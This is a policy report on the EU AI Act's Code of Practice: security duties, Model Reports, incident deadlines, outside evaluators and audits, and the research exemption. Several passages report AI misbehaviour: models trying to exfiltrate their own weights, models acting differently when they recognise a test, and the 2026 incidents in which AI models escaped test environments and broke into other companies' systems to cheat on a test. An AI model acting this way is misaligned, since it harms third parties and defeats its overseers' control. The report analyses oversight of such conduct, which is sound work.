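Samwald and colleagues distinguish between safety measures, which limit the harm a model can do, and security measures, which stop people from stealing the model or gaining unauthorised access to it. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give access to a small group first. The company can choose among these, but its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it releases the model. Input filters, for example, offer little protection once people can download the weights and run the model without the filters.

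The company must name the attackers its security is meant to keep out. At a minimum, these include hostile insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The insiders include AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who already have substantial hacking infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must also include government hackers if it expects them to attack.

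An appendix lists the security measures. The company must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them and check the background of people with access. It must also run models in isolated environments and have teams try to break in. It may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It also ends when the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. The first exemption makes sense where theft is concerned, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But it also means that as open models improve, companies may no longer have to protect their older models.

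### The Model Report

The company collects the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, how people will use it and which principles it should follow. It also includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and how it reached that decision. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, so that the AI Office can check for them later.

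The report includes all the test results that matter for understanding the risks and explains how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant test, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only the model's best behaviour, and they let officials see when a model failed a test for a trivial reason, such as a software bug. The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

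The public sees much less. A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this because outsiders can't properly scrutinise what companies do. Some details, such as how testers got past a safeguard, should stay secret, but a company can leave those out and still publish a summary.

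Models that are no riskier than an earlier one get a lighter process. A company can compare its new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well. The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no change that would materially increase the risk. The company can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly updates of the Model Report.

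The reference model must normally have been through the full process. But a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can also serve, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company can therefore judge a new model's safety against an older one that nobody assessed under these rules. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the process it skipped.

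### A calendar for one model

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has signed the chapter, has no Framework yet and wants to release the model in the EU on 1 June 2027. The dates below use the latest permitted day for each pre-release deadline, count Monday to Friday as business days and ignore public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company settles its training plan and knows the model will pass 10^25 operations | The two weeks for notifying the Commission begin |
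| 25 January | It notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing |
| 1 February | The main training run starts | The copyright policy must be in place |
| 19 February | The model passes 10^25 operations | No new deadline, because the company has already given notice |
| 22 February | The company confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
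| 1 March | The AI Office gets access to the unredacted Framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
| 7 April | The training run ends | No deadline |
| 12 April to 7 May | Testers carry out the main evaluations | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most of them |
| 28 May | The company completes the full assessment and judges the risks acceptable | Before release |
| 1 June | The company releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |

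"Confirmed" means that the Framework has received the approvals that the company's own rules require. The AI Office doesn't have to approve it.

For this model, the four-week limit determines when the Framework is due. The two-week limit would set the deadline only if the company released the model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission. If it released the model after five weeks, for instance, it would have to confirm the Framework within three weeks of the notification. It would then have five business days to send the Framework to the AI Office, which might receive it only one week before release.

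To make a release easier, a signatory may delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days, in this case until 22 June, but only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must also send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any information about important changes in the wider risks from AI. So people in the EU could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. The signatory must still finish its assessment before release.

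### When the company has to assess the model again

After release, the company monitors the model through methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. It must also give some outside evaluators free access. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, it must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

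The grounds can be a change in the model, in how people use it or in what the company knows. The model might gain new tools or more computing power for each answer. A similar model from another company might cause a serious incident. Researchers might develop a much better test that casts doubt on the old results.

If the company decides in September 2027 to let its model control users' computers, and this materially changes what the model can do, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the feature. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. If an outside event prompts the update, the company only has to act within a "reasonable amount of time".

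If the model is still among the company's most capable, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, so the first would be due by 1 December 2027. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The company must also review the Framework at least every 12 months after release, so the first review would be due by 1 June 2028. It checks whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

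### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time limit for the first report depends on the harm, and Samwald and colleagues allow extra time only in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
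| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. The company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model led to the harm, even indirectly.

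The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved, what the company is doing in response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A full analysis of the cause can come later, but the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

If the company learned on 4 October 2027 that criminals had used its model in a serious cyberattack, its first report would be due by 9 October. If it sent the report that day, the first update would be due by 6 November. If it resolved the incident on 15 November, the final report would be due by 14 January 2028. The company would also have to consider whether the attack undermined its reasons for judging the model acceptable, and if so, assess the model again.

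The deadlines are clear, but it may be hard to tell whether a model was involved. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this problem for AI agents, which take many actions with little human supervision. An agent that deletes a hospital's records may combine one company's model, another's software and a third's tools, while the hospital sets the agent's permissions. The three companies and the hospital each hold only part of the evidence. Samwald and colleagues try to solve this by having signatories keep relevant records before anything goes wrong and tell customers and users how to report incidents. They add that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly more willing to submit one.

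### What does following the Code prove?

Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. Even following it in full is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to Samwald and colleagues. Only official European standards, which the Act calls harmonised standards, give companies that follow them a "presumption of conformity".

Under a legal presumption of compliance, the authorities assume that a company complies unless they have a reason to conclude otherwise. A signatory gets no such presumption. It has a recognised way to show that it complies, but the Commission can still find that its risk assessment or security fell short of Article 55.

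Several commentators, including CSET and Gardhouse and colleagues (2026), have wrongly said that signatories to the Code of Practice benefit from a presumption of conformity. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already stated that the Code brings no such presumption. Recital 41 of the EU's July 2026 amending law confirmed this by giving codes of practice only "limited legal effect".

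After the amendment, the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still refers to an "approved" code, although formal approval no longer exists. Under Recital 41, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission found the Code of Practice adequate on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

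The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for that chapter's duties. CSET expects the Code to also show providers that don't sign how thorough their own compliance methods need to be.

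### Can companies be trusted to set their own limits?

In the cyber example, the company set the start of its second tier at 50 successes. Another company could choose 70, or use a smaller safety margin, and release a model that the first would have held back. CSET acknowledges that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic have no part in that decision. CSET also cites assessments from before the Code took effect in which almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk, and warns that commercial interests can discourage caution.

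Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rest of the chapter, which often requires "appropriate" measures and leaves the company to choose and justify them. They expect this to produce conflicting interpretations and make enforcement harder. The glossary partly supports them. It defines a measure as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose. A company can meet that standard through "best practice", which means what providers of these models accept as best, so the test isn't demanding if the whole industry is careless. Samwald and colleagues set a higher standard for the Framework as a whole and for model evaluations. Both must be at least "state of the art", defined as going beyond best practice.

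The drafters address the problem of self-set limits by attaching conditions. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must justify them in writing and add a safety margin. It must also give the AI Office its unredacted Framework before release. Where the science is too weak for a complete assessment, the recitals call for precaution. CSET considers it critical that companies define their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is at stake.

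There is also a practical case for letting companies set the numbers. Nobody has an agreed measure of how much a model increases the danger of a biological attack, and a figure written into the Code in 2025 could have become outdated as quickly as the compute threshold. Companies know their models best and can change a test when it stops working. These are reasons to let companies propose limits, but a regulator could still have the power to approve or reject them before release.

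CSET's point about advance definition is weaker than it looks, because a company can update its Framework at any time, provided the new version is still state of the art and a changelog records what changed and why. Suppose the developer in the example found in May that its model had managed 60 break-ins, and moved the start of the second tier from 50 to 75. Even with the margin of ten added, the model would now be below the tier. The AI Office would receive the new Framework and the reasons for the change within five business days after the company confirmed it, and could challenge them. But if the company confirmed the change in the last few days before release, the model could be on the market before the Office had read the new Framework.

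## Does anyone outside the company check the tests?

A general-purpose AI model doesn't need a public authority's approval before its release in the EU, whereas a new medicine can't be sold until a regulator has authorised it. Articles 51 to 56, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, set out the rules for models and include no licence or approval step. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before release. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't have to do so before release.

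Outside checks depend mostly on the Code of Practice. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who does it, and Recital 114 allows either internal or independent external testing. Providers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter usually have to bring in outside evaluators, while those that haven't signed can try to satisfy the Act with tests by their own staff.

### Four checks that people call an audit

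The word "audit" causes some of the confusion, because people use it for very different checks. Take the developer in the previous section, whose model succeeded in 42 of 100 simulated break-ins:

- In the company's own evaluation, its staff run the break-ins and record the score.
- In an independent external evaluation, people from outside the company run the same test on the model, or a better one.
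- In an audit, an outside party examines the company as well as the model. It might check whether staff ran the tests as the Framework describes, whether they tested the version that customers get, and whether managers really added the safety margin of ten before the release.
- In an approval procedure, a public authority studies the evidence and decides whether the model may go on sale.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" in the third sense, to mean checking a company's safety and security claims, and its systems and practices, against a standard, with access to non-public information. The Act requires the company to do its own evaluation, and the Code adds an external one. Neither requires a full audit or an approval.

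Some checks fall between an evaluation and an audit. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes "methodology reviews," in which outsiders review how the company evaluates and interprets risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes similar "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders check whether a developer's conclusions follow from its tests. These reviews examine a company's reasoning but can leave out most of what it does.

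### What outside evaluators should get

The safety chapter of the Code, published by the European Commission, requires outside evaluators to assess each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators qualify if they know the risk well, have experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. They don't need a licence. The company chooses them and explains its choice in the Model Report.

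Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers, including the 20 business days for most tests. They should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt and earlier test results. The company can't store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the test, which would make later scores unreliable.

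It is less clear how far evaluators may look inside the model. The company must give them "adequate" access, which includes the model's internal workings only "as appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the numbers inside the model and train it further. "White-box" access gives them complete access to the model.

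The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions, and asks 1,000 times, has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Users who ask a million times will get it about 100 times. An evaluator with grey-box access can look at the probability the model assigns to each word and estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

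Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access suitable for minor updates and grey-box access suitable for significant jumps in capabilities. They match grey-box access to the Code's "state of the art", its minimum standard for model evaluations. If they are right, evaluators of a leading company's new model should normally see more than its answers.

### How the outside check can disappear

The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. One, described in the previous section, is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The company makes that judgement itself, so its own tests can determine whether anyone else tests the model. Outsiders may never have tested the reference model either.

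At least for cyber risk, this exception shouldn't cover a model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor. But a poor benchmark could hide the improvement. If the old model solves 97 of 100 tasks, a far better one can gain only three points. The company must use state-of-the-art benchmarks and consider other signs of higher risk. These requirements should rule out such an easy test, but the company chooses the benchmarks.

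The other exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator early enough and can't appoint one. Suppose the developer that plans to release its model on 1 June 2027 publishes a call for evaluators on 15 March and closes it on 9 April, after 20 business days. Two groups apply, but one has no staff free until July and the other rejects the confidentiality terms. The developer then starts its own tests on 12 April, as planned.

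The company must allow for the extra uncertainty, so it raises its safety margin from ten break-ins to 15. The model now counts as having managed 57 break-ins instead of 52. It is still in the second tier, which starts at 50, so it needs the same safeguards. The company releases the model on time. The company has to justify the missing evaluation in the Model Report, but the AI Office may not receive that report until the day of release or later.

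The AI Office could object that the company started its search too late or offered unreasonable terms. But the exception sets no minimum fee and doesn't require the company to postpone the release until an evaluator is free. A company that made an unattractive offer could therefore look much like one that faced a real shortage, at least on paper. Without an exception, though, a few small organisations could block a release because they were too busy to evaluate the model.

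### Tests before release in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators have often had far less than 20 business days. Anthropic gave them about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models it released in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues, who compiled these figures, argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

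Evaluators' access was also limited. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 could use a model only as ordinary customers could. A few got more. For example, OpenAI told METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Short tests are better than none, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because evaluators may have missed a danger.

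The companies can also withdraw voluntary access. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would reportedly not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This doesn't necessarily breach the Code, since a signatory can choose other evaluators, but few of those evaluators have a government's resources.

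More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such a test can't catch harm that a model causes earlier, inside the company. It also reveals little about the company's own controls, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo Research has an interest in the deeper access it recommends, but the first two points don't depend on who makes them.

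### How other EU checks compare

EU law requires different checks for high-risk AI systems and for the largest online platforms:

| Check | Who does it | What it verifies | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the Code | An evaluator chosen by the developer | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work, for a given risk | Before release |
| Conformity assessment of a high-risk AI system | Usually the company itself, sometimes an outside inspection body | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements, for example on data, records, human oversight and accuracy | Before the system goes on the market |
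| Audit under the Digital Services Act | An independent auditor chosen and paid by the platform | Whether the platform met its legal duties and kept the commitments it made under codes of conduct | At least once a year |

Companies often carry out conformity assessments themselves. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool checks its own system and paperwork. Outside bodies mainly inspect some biometric systems and products that already required outside inspection, such as many medical devices. A leading model may therefore get more outside testing than a hiring tool, although the hiring tool has to meet requirements set by law and the model's developer sets its own limits on risk.

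The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, comes closer to requiring a full audit. Article 37 requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The audit covers the platform's past conduct and doesn't determine whether the platform may launch a new feature.

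Developers of AI models have no equivalent duty in the EU, even if they sign the Code. The Code mentions outside auditors as an option, and requires regular outside security reviews only where a company lacks the expertise to check its own security. In Illinois, SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

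### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that a sound test of one model can still give a false picture of the company. Evaluators may examine the best-known model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may later loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools. Combining parts that are each safe may also create new dangers. And safeguards on a chatbot don't help much if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server.

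They therefore want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and management together. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
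| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Careless practices, selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's hardware, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

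In the break-in example, a level 1 auditor could test the model but would largely rely on the company's own account of how it made its decision. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and read the records of the decision. Neither auditor could reliably detect deliberate deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best meet level 1, and that the leading developers reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence, including test results and descriptions of its safeguards.

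The paper's main point is hard to dispute, since a company's risks depend on more than one model. But the higher levels are still largely a research plan, and the costs are loose estimates. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, which would gain from a larger market for that work.

### Auditors, secrets, money and standards

One obstacle is the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models. They suggest partnering these organisations with large professional firms, giving academics extra training, and creating a programme to accredit auditors. They think this could supply enough people for the lower levels, though not for the highest. That seems plausible, but the Code's external evaluations need many of the same experts.

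Companies also worry that their secrets will leak. An auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another, and details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help criminals. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. AI companies could let auditors read documents on site, give them monitored computers, or divide the work so that no one sees everything. They could also use secure hardware that lets auditors run tests while protecting both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only with small systems outside normal use. So the case for sharing documents safely is stronger than the case for sharing the internals of a large model.

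Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor gives the auditor a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting scandal. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, avoid relying on one client, and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on which works best.

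Paying auditors from a different source wouldn't make them fully independent, because they would still need the company to give them access to its models. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may be refused access to the next model. Requiring audits by law would help, since the company could no longer go without one, but it could still look for a more lenient auditor, as platforms can under the Digital Services Act.

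There are also no settled standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess these models, what the assessments should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can take away their accreditation. It would keep audit goals fixed and let the methods change with the technology.

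Better auditing methods wouldn't settle what counts as safe enough. An auditor can confirm that a company kept to its own risk limits, but a company with lax limits could pass. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful safety standards to check against, and those standards have to come from outside the audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work in their offices. In March, an employee of the non-profit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, also a non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

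Both visits had a narrow scope. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Charnock and colleagues, who describe the two visits in their paper on embedded assessments, recommend a permanent arrangement with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under this arrangement, the company could remove sensitive details from the reports, but not findings that only made it look bad.

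The heads of both companies have since promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. No EU rule required OpenAI to provide that access, so the evaluators can examine only what the company agrees to show them.

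## Do the duties apply to a model that has not been released?

OpenAI was running an internal test in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Act ties most of its duties to release, so a company in that position can argue that the Act didn't yet apply. Lawyers disagree about whether this argument works, and the Act's wording partly supports each side.

Two provisions suggest that the duties do not apply before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development from the whole Act until the company places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Together, these provisions are usually called the research exemption.

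Other provisions make little sense if the duties begin only at release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends.

The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, a scholarly guide to the Act's chapter on models, sets out the best arguments on each side of such questions. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, concedes in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the commentary, examines in detail whether the duties apply to a model that has not been released.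 Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which wants closer outside scrutiny of what companies do before release.

The answer depends on what the company is doing with the model.

### A model still in testing

The argument for exempting unreleased models starts with the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a model in the lab isn't yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, it can't be one with systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it. Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, so the word "development" in Article 55 can't widen it.

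But this reading leaves "development" in Article 55 with almost no meaning. It also makes the early notification odd, because a company would have to give notice of a model that doesn't yet legally count as one. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company from the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. The Code of Practice addresses the second question. Its signatories assess risks along the model's entire life cycle and continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't add duties to it.

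Most of the text fits a middle reading, in which the duties begin when a company releases a model but also cover the model's development. On release, the company must be able to show that it dealt with the risks that arose while it built and tested the model. If it never releases the model, it has no duties under Article 55.

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model planned for release on 1 June 2027 escapes on 20 April, in the second week of the main evaluations, and causes a serious cybersecurity breach at another firm. The developer notices the same day. On the broadest reading, the developer must submit its first report by 25 April. On the middle reading, it doesn't have to report at once, but it must deal with the escape in the assessment it finishes before release. On the narrowest reading, it has no duty under Article 55 until 1 June.

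If the escape alarms the developer into scrapping the model, the AI Office has a right to a report only under the broadest reading. That is an unattractive result, since a regulator would particularly want to know about a model that was too dangerous to release.

Even so, the wording favours exempting ordinary testing. Pistillo argues that the Act covers much internal use, but accepts that work before any kind of deployment arguably falls outside it. It is unclear how much of that work is exempt. Apollo Research's own summary lists planning, the main training run and later improvements to the model. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well.

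### A model used only inside the company

Companies often use their best models themselves before customers can. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Staff may use such a model for legal work, recruitment or programming, or to help develop the next model. A Californian law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no such provision.

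The best argument against coverage rests on a difference in wording in Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Lawmakers presumably chose to leave out "putting into service" for models.

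One reply is that "placing on the market" could include internal use. Placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, which another EU regulation defines to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would erase most of the difference between the two phrases.

The argument that Pistillo finds more persuasive depends on how companies use a model. A model can't do much office work without software that gives it files, tools and permissions, and the model and software together are an AI system. When the company lets its staff use that system, it puts the system into service. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a position paper about academic research, also reads "putting into service" as covering in-house use. The last step is Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider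 builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's commentary, calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and says it is regrettable that the Commission's guidelines quote the rule without explaining its limits.

Recital 97 also makes an exception for models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, models with systemic risk don't qualify. On the Commission's view, a leading developer therefore can't rely on this exception for its most capable model.

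The argument still has two weak points. It relies on a recital rather than an article of the Act. And a company's own use counts as putting a system into service only if it happens "in the Union", a phrase Pistillo considers unclear. If only engineers in San Francisco use the model, it is hard to see what has reached the EU. The case is stronger if staff in a Dublin office use it too.

Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act could then apply to a weak, specialised system that a company uses in-house but not to the company's most capable model. That would be strange, but it may be a better reason to amend the Act than to interpret it more broadly than its wording supports.

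Some internal models might qualify for a separate exemption in Article 2(6), which covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim that this covers a model that automates AI research. Pistillo thinks few such models would qualify, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. EU chemicals law similarly treats controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw counts as scientific research, while using a model to make the next commercial model cheaper to train counts as product-oriented.

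The analogy is imperfect. Nobody knows what a tonne corresponds to in AI, and Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is science on an enormous scale. The word "sole" sets a firmer limit. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts, or that the company plans to sell, doesn't exist only for science.

### An unreleased successor to a model on sale

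Whether a successor counts as a new model depends on how the company made it. The Commission treats a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, so a later version from the same run is still the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that this holds both before and after release.

Suppose a developer sells a model in the EU and trains a stronger version from the same pre-training run. On the Commission's reading, the stronger version is legally a model already on the market. The research exemption ended when the first version came out, so Article 55 applies to the stronger version while it is still in the lab. A fresh pre-training run produces a new model, and the arguments about testing and internal use apply to it.

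This can have odd results. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could spend another 4 × 10^25 operations training it to write software, more than the original training took, and the result would still count as the same model. An outside company modifying that model would pass the Commission's indicator for a new model after 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A less capable model from a new training run might be exempt during testing. Outsiders can't rely on product names to tell whether two products are the same model, since a company can give two versions of one model different names.

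The life-cycle rule is only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could reject it. But it covers a common situation in which a company keeps improving a model that the public already uses, and it gives the company no reason to claim that each improvement is a research project.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The question became urgent after two incidents. On 22 July, *'Unprecedented': OpenAI model autonomously hacked another AI company* (Euronews, 2026) reported the break-in at Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) says two OpenAI models had escaped a secure test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

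In October, Euronews reported the Commission's investigation of both companies and asked whether the Act covers models that escape from testing (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contend the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

That is a defensible reading of Article 2(8) if the models were unreleased and the companies were only testing them. But Stan identifies one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI's test didn't take place before release, and the exemption doesn't cover it. On the Commission's reading, the exemption also doesn't apply if OpenAI was selling an earlier version from the same pre-training run. Anthropic's position depends on the same facts. The dispute may depend as much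 on release dates and training records as on legal theory.

The Commission hasn't treated testing as off limits. Constantin reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel about its first requests for information. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Five days later Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the Euronews report. These remarks imply that the Commission sees a role for itself, but they don't explain why the research exemption wouldn't apply. The Commission may need the companies' answers to find out whether the exemption applies.

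### Did the companies tell the AI Office?

OpenAI did notify the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Euractiv's 18 September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* mentions the notification, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators.

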